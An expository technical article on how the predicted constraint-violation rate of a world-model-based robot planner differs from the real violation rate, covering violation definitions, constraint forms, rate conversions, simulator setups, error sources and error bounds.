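# Predicted and real constraint violations in model-based planning

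## What does it mean for a planner to predict a violation?

In model-based planning, a program controls a robot, or any other machine that acts in steps, by forecasting the results of possible actions before the machine takes any of them. The forecasts come from a model, which engineers can write by hand as equations of motion or build by training a neural network on recordings of actions and their results. Researchers call such a network a world model, and they call the program that uses it to choose actions the planner.

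Most robots must respect some constraint while they pursue a goal, such as staying outside a region. A planner can test its forecasts against the constraint and calculate how often they violate it. An observer who records where the robot really went can apply the same test to that record. ("Real" here refers to the true state of the environment, whether the environment is a physical room or a simulator.) People call both results a violation rate. The two rates can differ because the forecasts are wrong, but also because one is calculated over plans and the other over episodes, or because the tests themselves differ.

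### The planning loop

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, set out the loop in a form that many recent systems share. An encoder network compresses the current camera image $o_1$ into a latent state $z_1$, a compact list of numbers on which the model makes all its predictions. The planner proposes a sequence of actions $a_1,\dots,a_H$, where $H$ is the planning horizon. A predictor network then works through the sequence one action at a time,

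$$\hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_1 = \mathrm{enc}(o_1),$$

and the resulting chain of predicted states is a rollout. (Authors in this field often write "imagined" for "predicted".) From the second step on, the predictor's input is its own earlier output, with no new image to correct it. The planner scores the rollout, in LeWorldModel by the squared distance between the last latent state and the latent state of a goal image, and adjusts the actions to improve the score. The robot executes the first $K$ actions, the camera supplies a new image, and the procedure starts again. Maes and colleagues execute only $K$ actions because prediction errors pile up along the rollout, and a fresh observation gives the next plan a clean start.

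Settings differ in how often the planner replans and how far ahead it predicts. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that steers real robot arms and replans after every action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), the planner works with 50 action sequences at a time, refines them over 30 rounds and predicts between 5 and 25 steps ahead. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), Zhu, Penachio and colleagues had a planner steer a ball past other moving balls by carrying out a whole plan of four, six or eight steps without observing the scene again or replanning.

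To predict a violation, the planner needs a readout, an additional network that turns a latent state back into a physical quantity. Distance to a goal image does not express a constraint. Zhu and colleagues point out that two balls nearly touching look almost the same as two balls colliding, so the two latent states may be close together even though only one violates the constraint. They trained a small network to recover the positions of the balls. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, trained one to estimate the distance in metres to the nearest hazard.

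Most planners of this type search by sampling. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws a batch of action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, rolls each one out, refits the distribution to the best-scoring few and draws again. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) does the same but weights sequences by the exponential of their score, so better ones have more influence on the next round. In Younger's versions, both methods run six rounds at every step and refit to the best eighth of the batch. Such planners usually handle a constraint in one of two ways. The first is to penalize the score of sequences that violate it. For balls of radius $r$, Zhu and colleagues add a cost proportional to $\max(0,\,2r-\text{distance})^2$ for each predicted overlap, while *LS3* (2021) gives violating sequences a large negative reward. The second is to rank every sequence that breaks the constraint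 below every sequence that keeps it. If too few sequences keep it, the planner in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) refits to the sequences with the lowest predicted cost.

Under either treatment, a planner can execute a plan that its own model predicts will violate a constraint. With a penalty, enough reward can outweigh the violation. With ranking, the planner falls back on the least bad sequence when it has found no safe one. A predicted violation rate above zero is therefore normal for these planners, and a real violation may or may not have been predicted. In the ball experiments with five moving balls and the larger training set, the penalty raised the share of collision-free runs from 79.8% to 90.6%. About 9% of runs still ended in a collision, and the published rates do not show how many of those collisions the model had predicted.

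Some planners also correct the commands. *Projection-Retraction MPPI* (2026) projects sampled commands so that a robot's tray keeps 0.02 m from an obstacle, without using a collision penalty. The correction still depends on a distance function and a description of how the robot moves.

### The same test on two sets of states

Let $h(s)$ be the signed clearance of a physical state $s$ from the hazard: the distance to the hazard's edge, counted as positive outside and negative inside. For a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$, and a robot at position $p$ whose own width is negligible,

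$$h(s) = \lVert p - c\rVert - r .$$

Write $\hat s_k$ for the state that the model predicts $k$ steps ahead, as the readout recovers it from the latent state, and $s_k$ for the state that the environment reaches after the same $k$ actions. Then

$$\text{predicted violation:}\ \min_{1\le k\le H} h(\hat s_k) < 0, \qquad \text{real violation:}\ \min_{1\le k\le H} h(s_k) < 0 .$$

The two formulas use the same function, actions and threshold, and differ only in the states. The second formula doesn't require the environment to contain the hazard as an object, since $h$ needs only the robot's true position and the coordinates of the disc. The first formula is limited because, as Younger writes, the planner "enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment".

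A missed violation is a real violation that results from executing a plan for which the model predicted none. A false alarm is a plan that the model predicts will violate a constraint but that would have been safe to execute. False alarms are harder to count because a planner that works properly tends to discard such plans, so nobody observes their outcomes.

The planning horizon causes another mismatch. A planner that looks ten steps ahead but executes only the first may predict a violation at step nine, then replan, and the robot may never reach the predicted state. This doesn't show that the prediction was wrong, because the robot took different actions. The two formulas can be compared only over steps that the planner predicted and the robot also executed.

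Published planners also use tests other than the plain minimum. Younger's planner requires that the estimated clearance, minus a buffer, shrink by no more than 5% from one step to the next. A robot one metre outside the buffer may therefore come at most five centimetres closer in a step, and a plan that closes faster fails even if every predicted state lies well outside the hazard. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) rolls out each action sequence several times, to reflect uncertainty about the dynamics, and judges it by the worst resulting route. A sequence could therefore pass on a single rollout but fail on the worst of twenty. Anyone who compares predicted violation rates across papers has to check what each paper counted as a violation.

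### Budgets, chances and rules for every step

The rule "stay out of the disc" can be written as a constraint in several mathematical forms that permit different behaviour. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven in common use. The table gives simplified versions of three, without the discounting of later steps that some of them include. $N$ is the number of steps in an episode that the robot spends inside the hazard.

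| Form | Condition | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost budget | $\mathbb{E}[N] \le d$ | Some unsafe steps, so long as the average stays within $d$ |
| Chance constraint | $\mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \le \delta$ | A violation of any length in a share $\delta$ of episodes |
| Rule for every step | $N = 0$ with probability 1 | No unsafe step at all |

Suppose one robot enters the disc for one step in every episode, while another enters it in one episode out of 100 but stays for 100 steps. Both average one unsafe step per episode, so both meet a budget of $d = 1$, but the first violates the constraint in 100% of its episodes and the second in 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a limit on the probability of collision during an episode is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost.

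Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode can also limit the probability of having at least one. Wachi and colleagues cite the inequality $\mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N]$, where $N$ is the number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.05 expected unsafe steps per episode therefore keeps the probability of a violation at or below 5%, but a budget of one or more puts no limit on that probability.

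Whether a planner reports a violation also depends on the form of the constraint. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) uses a budget, under which an action sequence is feasible if its predicted cumulative cost stays below a threshold. With a threshold of two unsafe steps, a plan that crosses the edge of the disc for one step is feasible, but it counts as a violation under the minimum-clearance test. Younger requires the constraint to hold at every step, and the formulas for $h$ above test the same rule.

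### Per step, per plan, per episode

Take a robot with a 0.1% chance of entering the hazard at each step, independently of every other step. The chance of at least one violation in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n ,$$

which comes to about 1% for a 10-step plan and about 63% for an episode of 1,000 steps. All three figures describe the same robot. A planner's log that says 0.1% and a test report that says 63% could both be correct, with a perfect model.

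The independence assumption is usually false, since a robot that is inside the disc at one step is likely to be inside at the next. Without it, the per-step rate is a poor guide to how many episodes contain a violation. If 0.1% of all steps are unsafe and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the average is one unsafe step per episode. That average could come from a robot that enters the disc for one step in every episode, which puts 100% of episodes in violation, or from one that spends one whole episode in a thousand inside the disc, which puts 0.1% in violation.

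Converting a per-episode violation rate to a per-step rate is just as imprecise. In Younger's main comparison, the proposed planner violated the constraint in 21% of episodes, each at most 1,000 steps long. If the violations were spread evenly over the steps, the rate would be about 0.02% per step, but about two thirds of them occurred in the first 300 steps.

Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ in how they count violations and which period they measure. Younger ends an episode at its first violation, so each episode contributes at most one, while other benchmarks let the robot continue and keep counting. Latyshev and colleagues report both the total cost of an evaluation episode and the average cost per step over all of training. The training average includes the early period when the robot had not yet learned much.

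Violation rates computed per plan can include the same predicted violation several times. A planner that replans at every step with a horizon of ten covers the same future moment in up to ten successive plans. One difficult spot on the route can therefore produce ten predicted violations but only one real violation, or none if the eleventh plan avoids it.

### A robot, a disc and an error of ten centimetres

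A small example makes the difference between the two rates calculable. A point robot must pass a disc-shaped hazard on its way to a goal. The disc has a radius of 0.2 m, the size of the hazards in Younger's experiments. For each plan the planner predicts $\hat h$, the clearance at the closest point of the pass, and the real clearance turns out to be

$$h = \hat h + e ,$$

where the error $e$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 m. The unit is one pass of the disc, and the robot executes the plan as it stands.

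If a plan has a predicted clearance of 0.05 m, the model predicts no violation. The robot still enters the disc if the error falls below −0.05 m, which is half a standard deviation below the mean and happens in about 31% of passes. A planner that always chose such plans would have a predicted violation rate of zero and a real rate of 31%, even though its model has no systematic bias. With a predicted clearance of 0.2 m, the real rate drops to 2.3%. A plan with a predicted clearance of −0.05 m counts as a predicted violation, but the robot would pass safely in 31% of cases.

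These percentages assume that the error has nothing to do with which plan the planner picks.

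## What can be measured when the simulator does not contain the hazard?

A researcher can type the coordinates of an imaginary disc-shaped hazard into the planner's constraint, run the robot in an empty simulated room and still count how often it crosses the disc's edge, because the test for a real violation needs only the robot's true position and the disc's coordinates. This allows an already trained model to be tested with a new constraint without rebuilding the simulator or recording new data. Because the room is empty, the researcher cannot learn what a collision would do to the robot. Real crossings are also counted only if someone compares the robot's true positions with the disc.

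### Four arrangements

A hazard can be part of the simulator's physics, as a solid object that stops or deflects the robot. It can also be a region that does not affect the robot's motion but makes the simulator return a cost, a number separate from the reward, or end the episode when the robot enters. If the simulator does not contain the hazard, a separate program can read the robot's true position at every step and log each entry into the region without passing anything to the planner. Or the hazard may exist only in the planner's constraint, with no independent check.

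| Where the hazard exists | Predicted violation rate | Real crossings | Physical consequences | Behaviour after a violation | Detours and lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Yes, if the planner has an explicit test | Yes, as contacts | Yes, as far as the physics engine models them | Yes | Yes |
| Cost signal or episode ending | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the episode continues | Yes, but an early ending also cuts the reward |
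| Planner, with a silent independent check | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for a robot that nothing has stopped | Yes |
| Planner only | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The two bottom rows describe the same simulator. A silent check takes a few lines of code, and a researcher who saved the true positions can run it long after the experiment. The method has precedents. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes an earlier set of grid worlds that measure safety with a performance function hidden from the agent.

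Detours and lost reward can be measured in every row because measuring them takes only two runs from the same starting point, one with the planner's constraint on and one with it off.

### Solid objects and marked floor

Published benchmarks don't always fit into one row. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a large set of simulated robot tasks with constraints, including the two that Younger used. Several of its objects come from Safety Gym, the OpenAI benchmark that Ray and colleagues introduced. In both benchmarks, "hazard" is the name of one type of object.

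| Object | Effect on the robot's motion | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | None: a circle on the floor | Entering the circle |
| Pillar | Solid and fixed | Touching it |
| Vase | Solid and movable | Touching or moving it |
| Gremlin | Solid and in motion | Touching it |
| Sigwall | None: a wall without a solid body | Crossing it outwards |
| Speed limit | None: there is no object | Moving too fast |

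Some solid objects carry no cost. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, the documentation page for the navigation tasks, lists eight hazards and one vase at level 1. The robot incurs a cost for driving over a hazard, which is a marked patch of clear floor, but not for hitting the vase. Ray and colleagues likewise assigned no cost to hitting a pillar in one of their box-pushing tasks.

The robot can sense the circles even though they have no body. At level 1 it receives 48 readings from a simulated distance sensor, 16 each for the goal, the hazards and the vases. By default, Ray and colleagues calculate these readings from the simulator's list of objects instead of tracing rays through the scene, so a circle on the floor registers much as a solid block does. A world model trained on the readings can learn to predict how near the circles are. Younger's method depends on this because it assumes that every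 observation includes a measured distance to the nearest violation, which he uses to train the clearance estimate.

Episode endings also vary. In the documented version of the task, episodes end only at the limit of 1,000 steps. Younger ended them at the first violation and cut the recorded training runs the same way, which reduced 2,022 runs of 1,000 steps to about 880,000 steps in total. This removed more than half of the data from which the model could have learned how the robot moves, even though the circles that count as violations cannot touch the robot.

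The size of the cost depends on the version. In Safety Gym, an unsafe step costs 1 by default. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page, which covers fixed objects, gives a hazard cost that is zero at the circle's edge and grows towards its centre. A low total could therefore come from many shallow entries or a few deep ones. Younger avoids this ambiguity by counting any step with a nonzero cost as a violation.

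Level 0 of the same navigation task has no hazards, and its only distance readings are the 16 for the goal. A disc added there only to the planner's constraint would be a planner-only hazard in the full sense. The Safety-Gymnasium code also has separate switches for whether the distance sensor detects an object and whether the object counts as a constraint, and users can change the cost formula and whether an object collides. Because users can mix these properties, the benchmark's name alone does not show which row of the first table an experiment belongs to.

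### Why the predicted rate comes out near zero

Suppose the planner treats the constraint as hard, so that it executes a plan predicted to violate it only when the search has found no safe plan. The predicted violation rate per plan, $\hat p$, then has two parts:

$$\hat p = P(\text{the model contains no safe plan}) + P(\text{it contains one, but the search misses it}).$$

Neither part compares a prediction with a true state. If the room has a way around the hazard and the solver is competent, the planner discards every plan that would raise the count. Both parts, and therefore $\hat p$, are then close to zero, however wrong the model is about where the robot will go.

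The real rate depends on other quantities. Let $m$ be the share of predicted-safe plans that violate the constraint when the robot executes them, and $u$ the same share among plans predicted to be unsafe. For plans that the robot executes in full, the real rate is

$$r = (1-\hat p)\,m + \hat p\,u .$$

As $\hat p$ approaches zero, $r$ approaches $m$, the rate of missed violations, which cannot be estimated from $\hat p$. Suppose one planner has $\hat p = 0$ and $m = 20\%$, and another has $\hat p = 10\%$, $m = 2\%$ and $u = 50\%$. The first has a real violation rate of 20% and the second 6.8%, so anyone who ranked them by predicted rate would choose the more dangerous one.

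Younger's results contain a similar reversal. His planner solves a series of simplified versions of the problem and certifies a plan if the series has settled and the plan satisfies the constraint in the model. On the level 1 task with no margin, the planner certified 97% of its steps, yet 57% of episodes ended in a real violation. Because the first figure counts steps and the second counts episodes, the few uncertified plans might account for many of the violations. The comparison across margins is stronger evidence of a reversal. When Younger required half a metre of extra clearance, the certified share fell to 58%, while real violations fell to 7% of episodes. The extra clearance made the planner's test stricter and the problem harder to solve, but real violations were still measured at the hazard's edge. At that margin, about 12% of steps settled on a plan that still broke the constraint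 in the model, and the other uncertified steps ran out of iterations.

For a planner that searches by sampling, the predicted rate also depends on the number of samples, even when the hazard and the model stay the same. If one action sequence in 1,000 is safe in the model, a single round of 512 independent draws contains no safe sequence about 60% of the time, because $(1-0.001)^{512} \approx 0.60$. With the 65,536 draws per round that Younger gave his larger samplers, the chance of drawing no safe sequence is practically zero.

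A solver can also break the constraint by averaging safe plans. If half of the best sequences pass the disc on the left and half on the right, their average goes through it. Younger's samplers therefore roll out the average, test it, and fall back on the best single sequence if it fails. A predicted violation rate above zero helps catch faults like this one.

Some predicted violations come after the real one. Once the robot is well inside the disc, every plan begins with unsafe states, so the planner logs one predicted violation after another until the robot gets out. An evaluation that pools all steps would count these as forecasts, although the real violation has already happened.

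The argument is weaker when the constraint is a penalty, because the predicted rate then partly reflects how heavy a penalty the researcher chose.

### Feasibility and the price of avoidance

The planner's figures can still be used to determine whether any route satisfies the constraint and how much longer or less rewarding that route is. Low, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) designed a study around these questions in *Path Planning in Physically Viable World Models*. They build a three-dimensional model of a place from photographs or drone video, simulate a flood or landslide in it, mark the ground that has become impassable and plan a route across what remains. Their "world model" combines this reconstruction with a physics engine, whereas the other systems discussed here use a trained predictor. They measure whether the original route survives, how much longer the detour is, how far the reachable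 area shrinks and whether any route to the goal exists.

Low and colleagues reconstructed one of their test scenes, a sandbox, from 36 phone photographs. It had sloping sides, a narrow channel down the middle and four cubes as obstacles. No landslide occurred in the real sandbox, so they simulated one from the left side and one from the right. Each time, the sand buried the passage the original route had used, and the planner then found a way around the cubes and the sand.

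The new routes avoid the sand, but this is not evidence of safety, because the planner's first stage, a search over a grid, cannot enter a blocked cell. The second stage smooths the route. Low and colleagues found that smoothing could pull a route back through blocked cells to shorten it, so they filled the space above those cells with virtual obstacles that penalize crossing them. The informative result is that a detour existed in both cases. They show the sandbox routes in pictures but do not give their lengths.

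For a ravine in Texas they do give lengths, relative to the route in dry conditions, for four pairs of start and goal.

| Pair | Low flood | Medium flood | High flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4% | +7.9% | +20.3% |
| 2 | +2.3% | +3.1% | +9.7% |
| 3 | +5.4% | +5.2% | No route |
| 4 | +1.2% | +3.6% | +7.2% |

The average detour is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs still have a route. In the high flood it is about 12%, but that average covers only the three pairs that still have one. There was almost no sign that pair 3 would lose its route, since its detour was not any longer in the medium flood than in the low one.

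Lost reward is similarly hard to interpret when a violation ends the episode, because a robot may collect less reward either by taking long detours or by being reckless and ending its episodes early. Younger's return on the level 1 task peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 m and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 m. When the hazard exists only in the planner, violations don't end the episode, so comparing runs with and without the constraint isolates the reward lost to avoidance.

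### Where the true answer comes from

Measuring a real violation rate requires a definition of the hazard that doesn't depend on the planner's model. This is easy when the hazard is a region on a map, such as the disc. The independent check should run at every simulator step, because the planner may predict states at wider intervals and the robot can clip the edge of the region between two predicted states.

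If the constraint is something a network has learned to recognize in images, such as "too close to a fragile object", the true state may not include any such quantity. Let $g$ be the learned test, applied to a latent state. An evaluator can then compare three results for the same moment:

$$g(\hat z_k), \qquad g(\mathrm{enc}(o_k)), \qquad \text{an outside label for } s_k .$$

One measurement applies the constraint test to the predicted latent state, and a second applies it to the latent state of the image that the camera recorded. A difference between the two results reflects errors in predicting the motion. Only an outside label of whether the robot violated the constraint can reveal errors in the test itself. For example, a network that fails to recognize glass tables will fail on both states, so the two results will agree even when the robot hits the table. The label can come from the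 simulator's list of objects, from people who inspect the images, or from a sensor that the planner does not use.

In *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026) used a separate sensor signal in this way, but to measure success rather than a hazard. Their robot arm pushed a 50 mm cube across a table. The planner received colour images from an overhead camera, while the camera's depth readings went only to the program that located the cube for scoring. A trial succeeded if the cube ended within 25 mm of its target and the arm stayed within a set boundary. The better of their two planners solved 29 of 30 problems, while CEM and MPPI each solved 23.

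These planners grow a tree of predicted latent states, one action at a time. A conventional tree planner tests each new state for collisions and discards those that fail. Gao and colleagues' planner does not, because the learned model "provides no such check". The model represents obstacles only through their effect on motion. It learned from recordings in which walls stopped things, so it predicts no movement into a wall. When a plan drives at a wall, the model predicts a lack of progress, which leaves no predicted violation to count. Gao and colleagues rely on replanning to correct such errors. They judge the results in the true environment and note that reaching the goal in the learned model does not guarantee success there.

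The walls in the simulated maze are the reverse of a planner-only hazard, because they are part of the physics and the planner has no explicit constraint for them. If someone drew an imaginary disc on the maze floor, this planner would have no way to avoid it, because no recording shows the disc affecting anything. It would need an additional readout of the robot's position and a test of whether that position is inside the disc. The arm's boundary is closer to a silent check, since the planning objective Gao and colleagues describe is a distance to the goal, with no term for the boundary. Their success counts do not show how many failures, if any, came from crossing it.

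Some constraints can't be defined independently of the model. For example, a researcher might require the planner to stay in the region of latent space where training data was plentiful. That region doesn't correspond to a physical place, and it changes whenever someone retrains the encoder. The evaluator can encode real images and check whether they fall inside the region, but this check still relies on the model's encoder, so the constraint has no real violation rate.

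Once the landslide simulation has finished, the buried area is a fixed region on a map, and a check could record whether a robot driving through the sandbox enters it. But the undisturbed sandbox can't show whether a real landslide would have covered the same ground. The region's outline also depends on settings chosen by Low and colleagues, who gave the sandbox sand a friction angle of 15°, compared with 45° for the ground at the ravine. A lower angle lets a slope collapse more easily. They acknowledge that their assessments depend on how faithful the physical model is, and that it is difficult to use real hardware to test hazards that exist only in simulation.

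### What a silent check leaves out

When the hazard exists only in the planner and an independent check detects crossings, a crossing has no effect on the robot, which drives through the disc and keeps collecting reward. A pillar of the same radius would have stopped or deflected the robot and changed all its later positions. The number of steps spent inside the disc is therefore a poor estimate of how long the robot would be in contact with a solid pillar, and a success rate that includes episodes with a crossing is too high.

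In another scene, a road crossing in an Alaskan village, Low and colleagues simulated a truck driven by a ball under constant torque, first on dry ground and then in floodwater. In the flood, the truck lost momentum and reached a critical depth before it finished crossing. Simulating the physics showed that the truck failed to get across, whereas a check against the water's outline would have recorded only that it entered the flood.

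Damage is also missing from the record because the simulator does not contain the hazard. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page, which covers movable objects, describes separate costs for touching a vase, displacing it and making it move fast. A log of positions shows when the robot entered the hazard area and how fast it was moving, but the simulation had no vase that could slide or fall.

The effect of a forced stop is easier to recover. An evaluator can cut each log at the first crossing and ignore all later reward, which gives the same result as ending the episode there. This does not work if the stopping rule also shaped the model's training data, as it did in Younger's experiments.

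The hazard is also missing from the observations. A real pillar would appear in the camera image, hide whatever stood behind it and change the latent state that the encoder produces. An imaginary disc leaves the image unchanged, so any prediction error measured near it is the model's error on empty floor. The error near a real object could be larger, particularly if the training data contained few such objects, or smaller if the object helped the model locate the robot. The same uncertainty applies to obstacles that researchers add at test time for diffusion planners, which generate a whole path at once from random noise. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to run the same task in a second simulator that contains the object.

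## Why can a plan that is safe in the model be unsafe when executed?

In the simplest case, the planner fixes a plan in advance and the robot carries it out without replanning. The robot can enter the unsafe disc even though the planner checked that every predicted state was outside it. At least six kinds of error can cause this, each arising at a different point between the camera image and the end of the plan.

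### From the camera image to the last step

The model may start from the wrong state. If a robot moves at 1 m/s and the camera image is a tenth of a second old, the robot is 10 cm further on than the image shows. Even a perfect model would then predict every later position from the wrong place. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such systems fail, distinguishes three sources of this error: an image that arrives late, an image that arrives on time but is misinterpreted by the encoder, and a remembered obstacle position that is out of date.

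Sometimes the observations do not show whether the system is currently violating a constraint. A colour camera, for example, may not show that a pan is overheating. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calls this an "estimation gap". It uses "prediction gap" for cases where the failure would be visible when it happened but cannot be forecast reliably from the available observations.

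The model's dynamics may also be wrong, so that it mispredicts the movement an action causes. These errors can build up along the rollout or appear abruptly. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a robot's predicted state jumped from the failure region to a safe state as soon as the situation left the range of the training data. A constraint test on the states after the jump would detect no violation.

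A rollout can lose information about the hazard itself. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, measured this in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained a probe, a small network that detects an obstacle from the latent state, and applied it both to latent states that the model had updated with a camera image and to states that it had imagined without one. They scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random scene with an obstacle higher than a random scene without one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 200 driving sequences, half of them with an obstacle, the AUC was 0.85 with the image, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after 15. The planner's estimate of its own uncertainty, based on the disagreement among five predictor networks, was barely better than guessing at detecting obstacles, with an AUC of 0.52.

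Kwon and colleagues tested only one trained model, and they trained their probe on states updated with images. The gap between the probe's average scores for the two kinds of scene shrank from 4.89 to 2.11, with nearly half the drop at the first imagined step. A probe that fitted imagined states badly would produce such a drop even if the model had lost no information. Kwon and colleagues reply that a constant mismatch cannot explain the further decline up to step 15. But the mismatch could grow along the rollout, and they agree that a probe trained on imagined states would be the clean test.

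A planner can also misread the constraint from a predicted state. A readout that works on encoded images may be inaccurate on predicted latent states. The encoder may also have discarded the detail that distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, so a test based on that latent state alone gives the same answer for both.

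A plan can also pass the test at every predicted step and break the constraint between two steps. If a robot moves a distance $d$ in a straight line between tests, it can cut into a disc of radius $r$ to a depth of

$$r-\sqrt{r^2-(d/2)^2}$$

while both tested positions lie on or outside the edge. For the disc of 0.2 m, that is 6 mm when the robot moves 0.1 m between tests and 2.7 cm when it moves 0.2 m. At 0.4 m it can drive straight through the centre.

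*Six-Degree-of-Freedom Aircraft Landing Trajectory Planning with Runway Alignment* (2024) contains a computed landing that met the aircraft's roll limit at every tested point but severely exceeded it within the first interval. An optimizer can lower its cost by violating constraints between tested points. In an example from *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction* (2024), a trajectory that met the constraints only at the tested points had a cost of 5.06, compared with 47.91 for one constrained throughout. Current robot planners are also affected. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), which deals with moving obstacles hidden from view, acknowledges that its implemented constraints do not exclude violations between samples. Younger likewise imposes his constraint only at discrete steps.

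A plan that was correct at every earlier stage can still go wrong during execution. A motor may reach its limit and deliver less than the command, or a command may take effect late. Wang and colleagues count this as an execution error only if the action that reached the environment differed from the planned one. If the robot received the planned action but moved differently from the prediction, the dynamics model was wrong. An evaluator needs a log of both the actions applied and the positions reached to tell these cases apart.

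Finally, the planner checks the constraint only up to the horizon. Suppose a plan ends with the robot 0.3 m from the hazard and moving towards it at 1 m/s, and the robot can brake at no more than 1 m/s². It needs 0.5 m to stop, so unless it can steer clear it will enter the hazard, even though every predicted state was outside it. Younger's limit on how fast the clearance may shrink rules out such plans in the model. Longer horizons made every planner safer in his experiments, but he trained a separate model for each horizon, so the improvement may have come from differences between the models rather than from the longer horizons.

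### How errors add up to a violation rate

Several of these errors can affect the same plan. In the disc example, suppose that four independent, unbiased errors affect the clearance at the closest point. Their standard deviations are 5 cm for the starting position, 7 cm for the dynamics, 4 cm for the readout and 3 cm for execution. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

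$$\sigma = \sqrt{5^2+7^2+4^2+3^2}=\sqrt{99}\approx 10\ \text{cm}.$$

The original example assumed this error of 0.1 m. If the total error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, a plan with predicted clearance $\hat h$ enters the disc with probability $\Phi(-\hat h/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Predicted clearance | Predicted violations | Real entries | Real entries with perfect dynamics |
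|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0 | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| 0.20 m | 0 | 2.3% | 0.2% |

Both plans have zero predicted violations because the test uses only the sign of the predicted clearance, not its size. Yet the robot is about seven times as likely to enter the disc when it follows the plan that passes closer to it. This is also why many planners require extra clearance.

The last column shows the results without the dynamics error, the largest of the four. Removing it halves the real rate for the closer plan, but the remaining errors still send the robot into the disc in about one pass out of 13. Improving only the dynamics model therefore could not bring the real rate down to the predicted one.

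Assuming unbiased error can understate the real violation rates. If the robot passes 5 cm nearer the disc than predicted on average, with the same random error, the real rates rise to 31% and 6.7%. A search can create this bias by favouring plans whose clearance the model overestimates.

### A bound based on one-step error

The disc calculation requires the size and shape of the error at the closest point. A more general argument requires only a limit on the model's one-step error. The error here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one in total variation. Suppose also that the model and the environment start in the same state and receive the same $H$ actions.

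Two distributions within $\varepsilon$ of each other share at least $1-\varepsilon$ of their probability. One can therefore draw the two next states jointly so that they coincide with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. When they coincide, the same argument applies to the next step, so the two sequences coincide at all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. In that case either both enter the hazard or neither does. The probabilities of entry within $H$ steps, $P$ in the environment and $\hat P$ in the model, therefore satisfy

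$$|P-\hat P| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H \le H\varepsilon .$$

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved the tighter expression in the middle for whole sequences of states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved it for the state at a given step, also by tracking the overlap between the two distributions. They criticize the usual linear bounds because these add a new error at every step, so the total misplaced probability eventually exceeds 1.

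For a model with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a plan of ten steps, $H\varepsilon$ is 10% and the tighter bound is 9.6%. If the model gives the plan no chance of entering the hazard, the robot will enter it at most about one time in ten. No bound smaller than the tighter one holds in general, as a pair of two-state systems adapted from Lobel and Parr shows. The model predicts that the robot always stays in a safe state, but in the environment the robot slips into the hazard with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step and stays there. The real and predicted probabilities of entering the hazard then differ by exactly the tighter bound.

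In most realistic cases, however, the bound is far above the true difference. Suppose a robot drives alongside a hazard for 25 steps at an intended distance of 20 cm. The model correctly predicts the robot's random sideways movement, which has a standard deviation of 1 cm per step, but not its drift of 1 mm per step towards the hazard. The total variation distance between the real and predicted one-step distributions is about 0.04, so $H\varepsilon$ is about 100% and the tighter bound is 64%. But the drift adds up to only 2.5 cm, and the robot's real probability of entering the hazard is below 0.05%.

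The bound is so loose because total variation ignores how far apart two predictions are. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) points out that it equals 1 whenever two distributions do not overlap, however close together they lie. Many latent world models, including Younger's, predict a single next state instead of a distribution. If the environment is also deterministic, a prediction that is off by a millimetre gives $\varepsilon = 1$, and the bound rules nothing out. The bound also treats all errors as if they could decide whether the robot enters the hazard, even errors far from it. And $\varepsilon$ must bound the error for every state and action, while a test on recorded data usually gives an average error over the recorded situations.

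Asadi and colleagues measure the error as a distance instead. They use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Let $\Delta$ be the largest one-step error, and let $K$ limit how much a single step can stretch the distance between two states. The error after $n$ steps is then at most

$$\Delta\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}).$$

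For the drifting robot, $K=1$ and $\Delta = 1$ mm, so the bound after 25 steps is 2.5 cm, exactly the true drift. But this bound can become useless too. In his main comparison, Younger used models whose dynamics networks could stretch latent distances by a factor of at most 1.5 per step. With $K=1.5$, the bound after ten steps is 113 times the one-step error.

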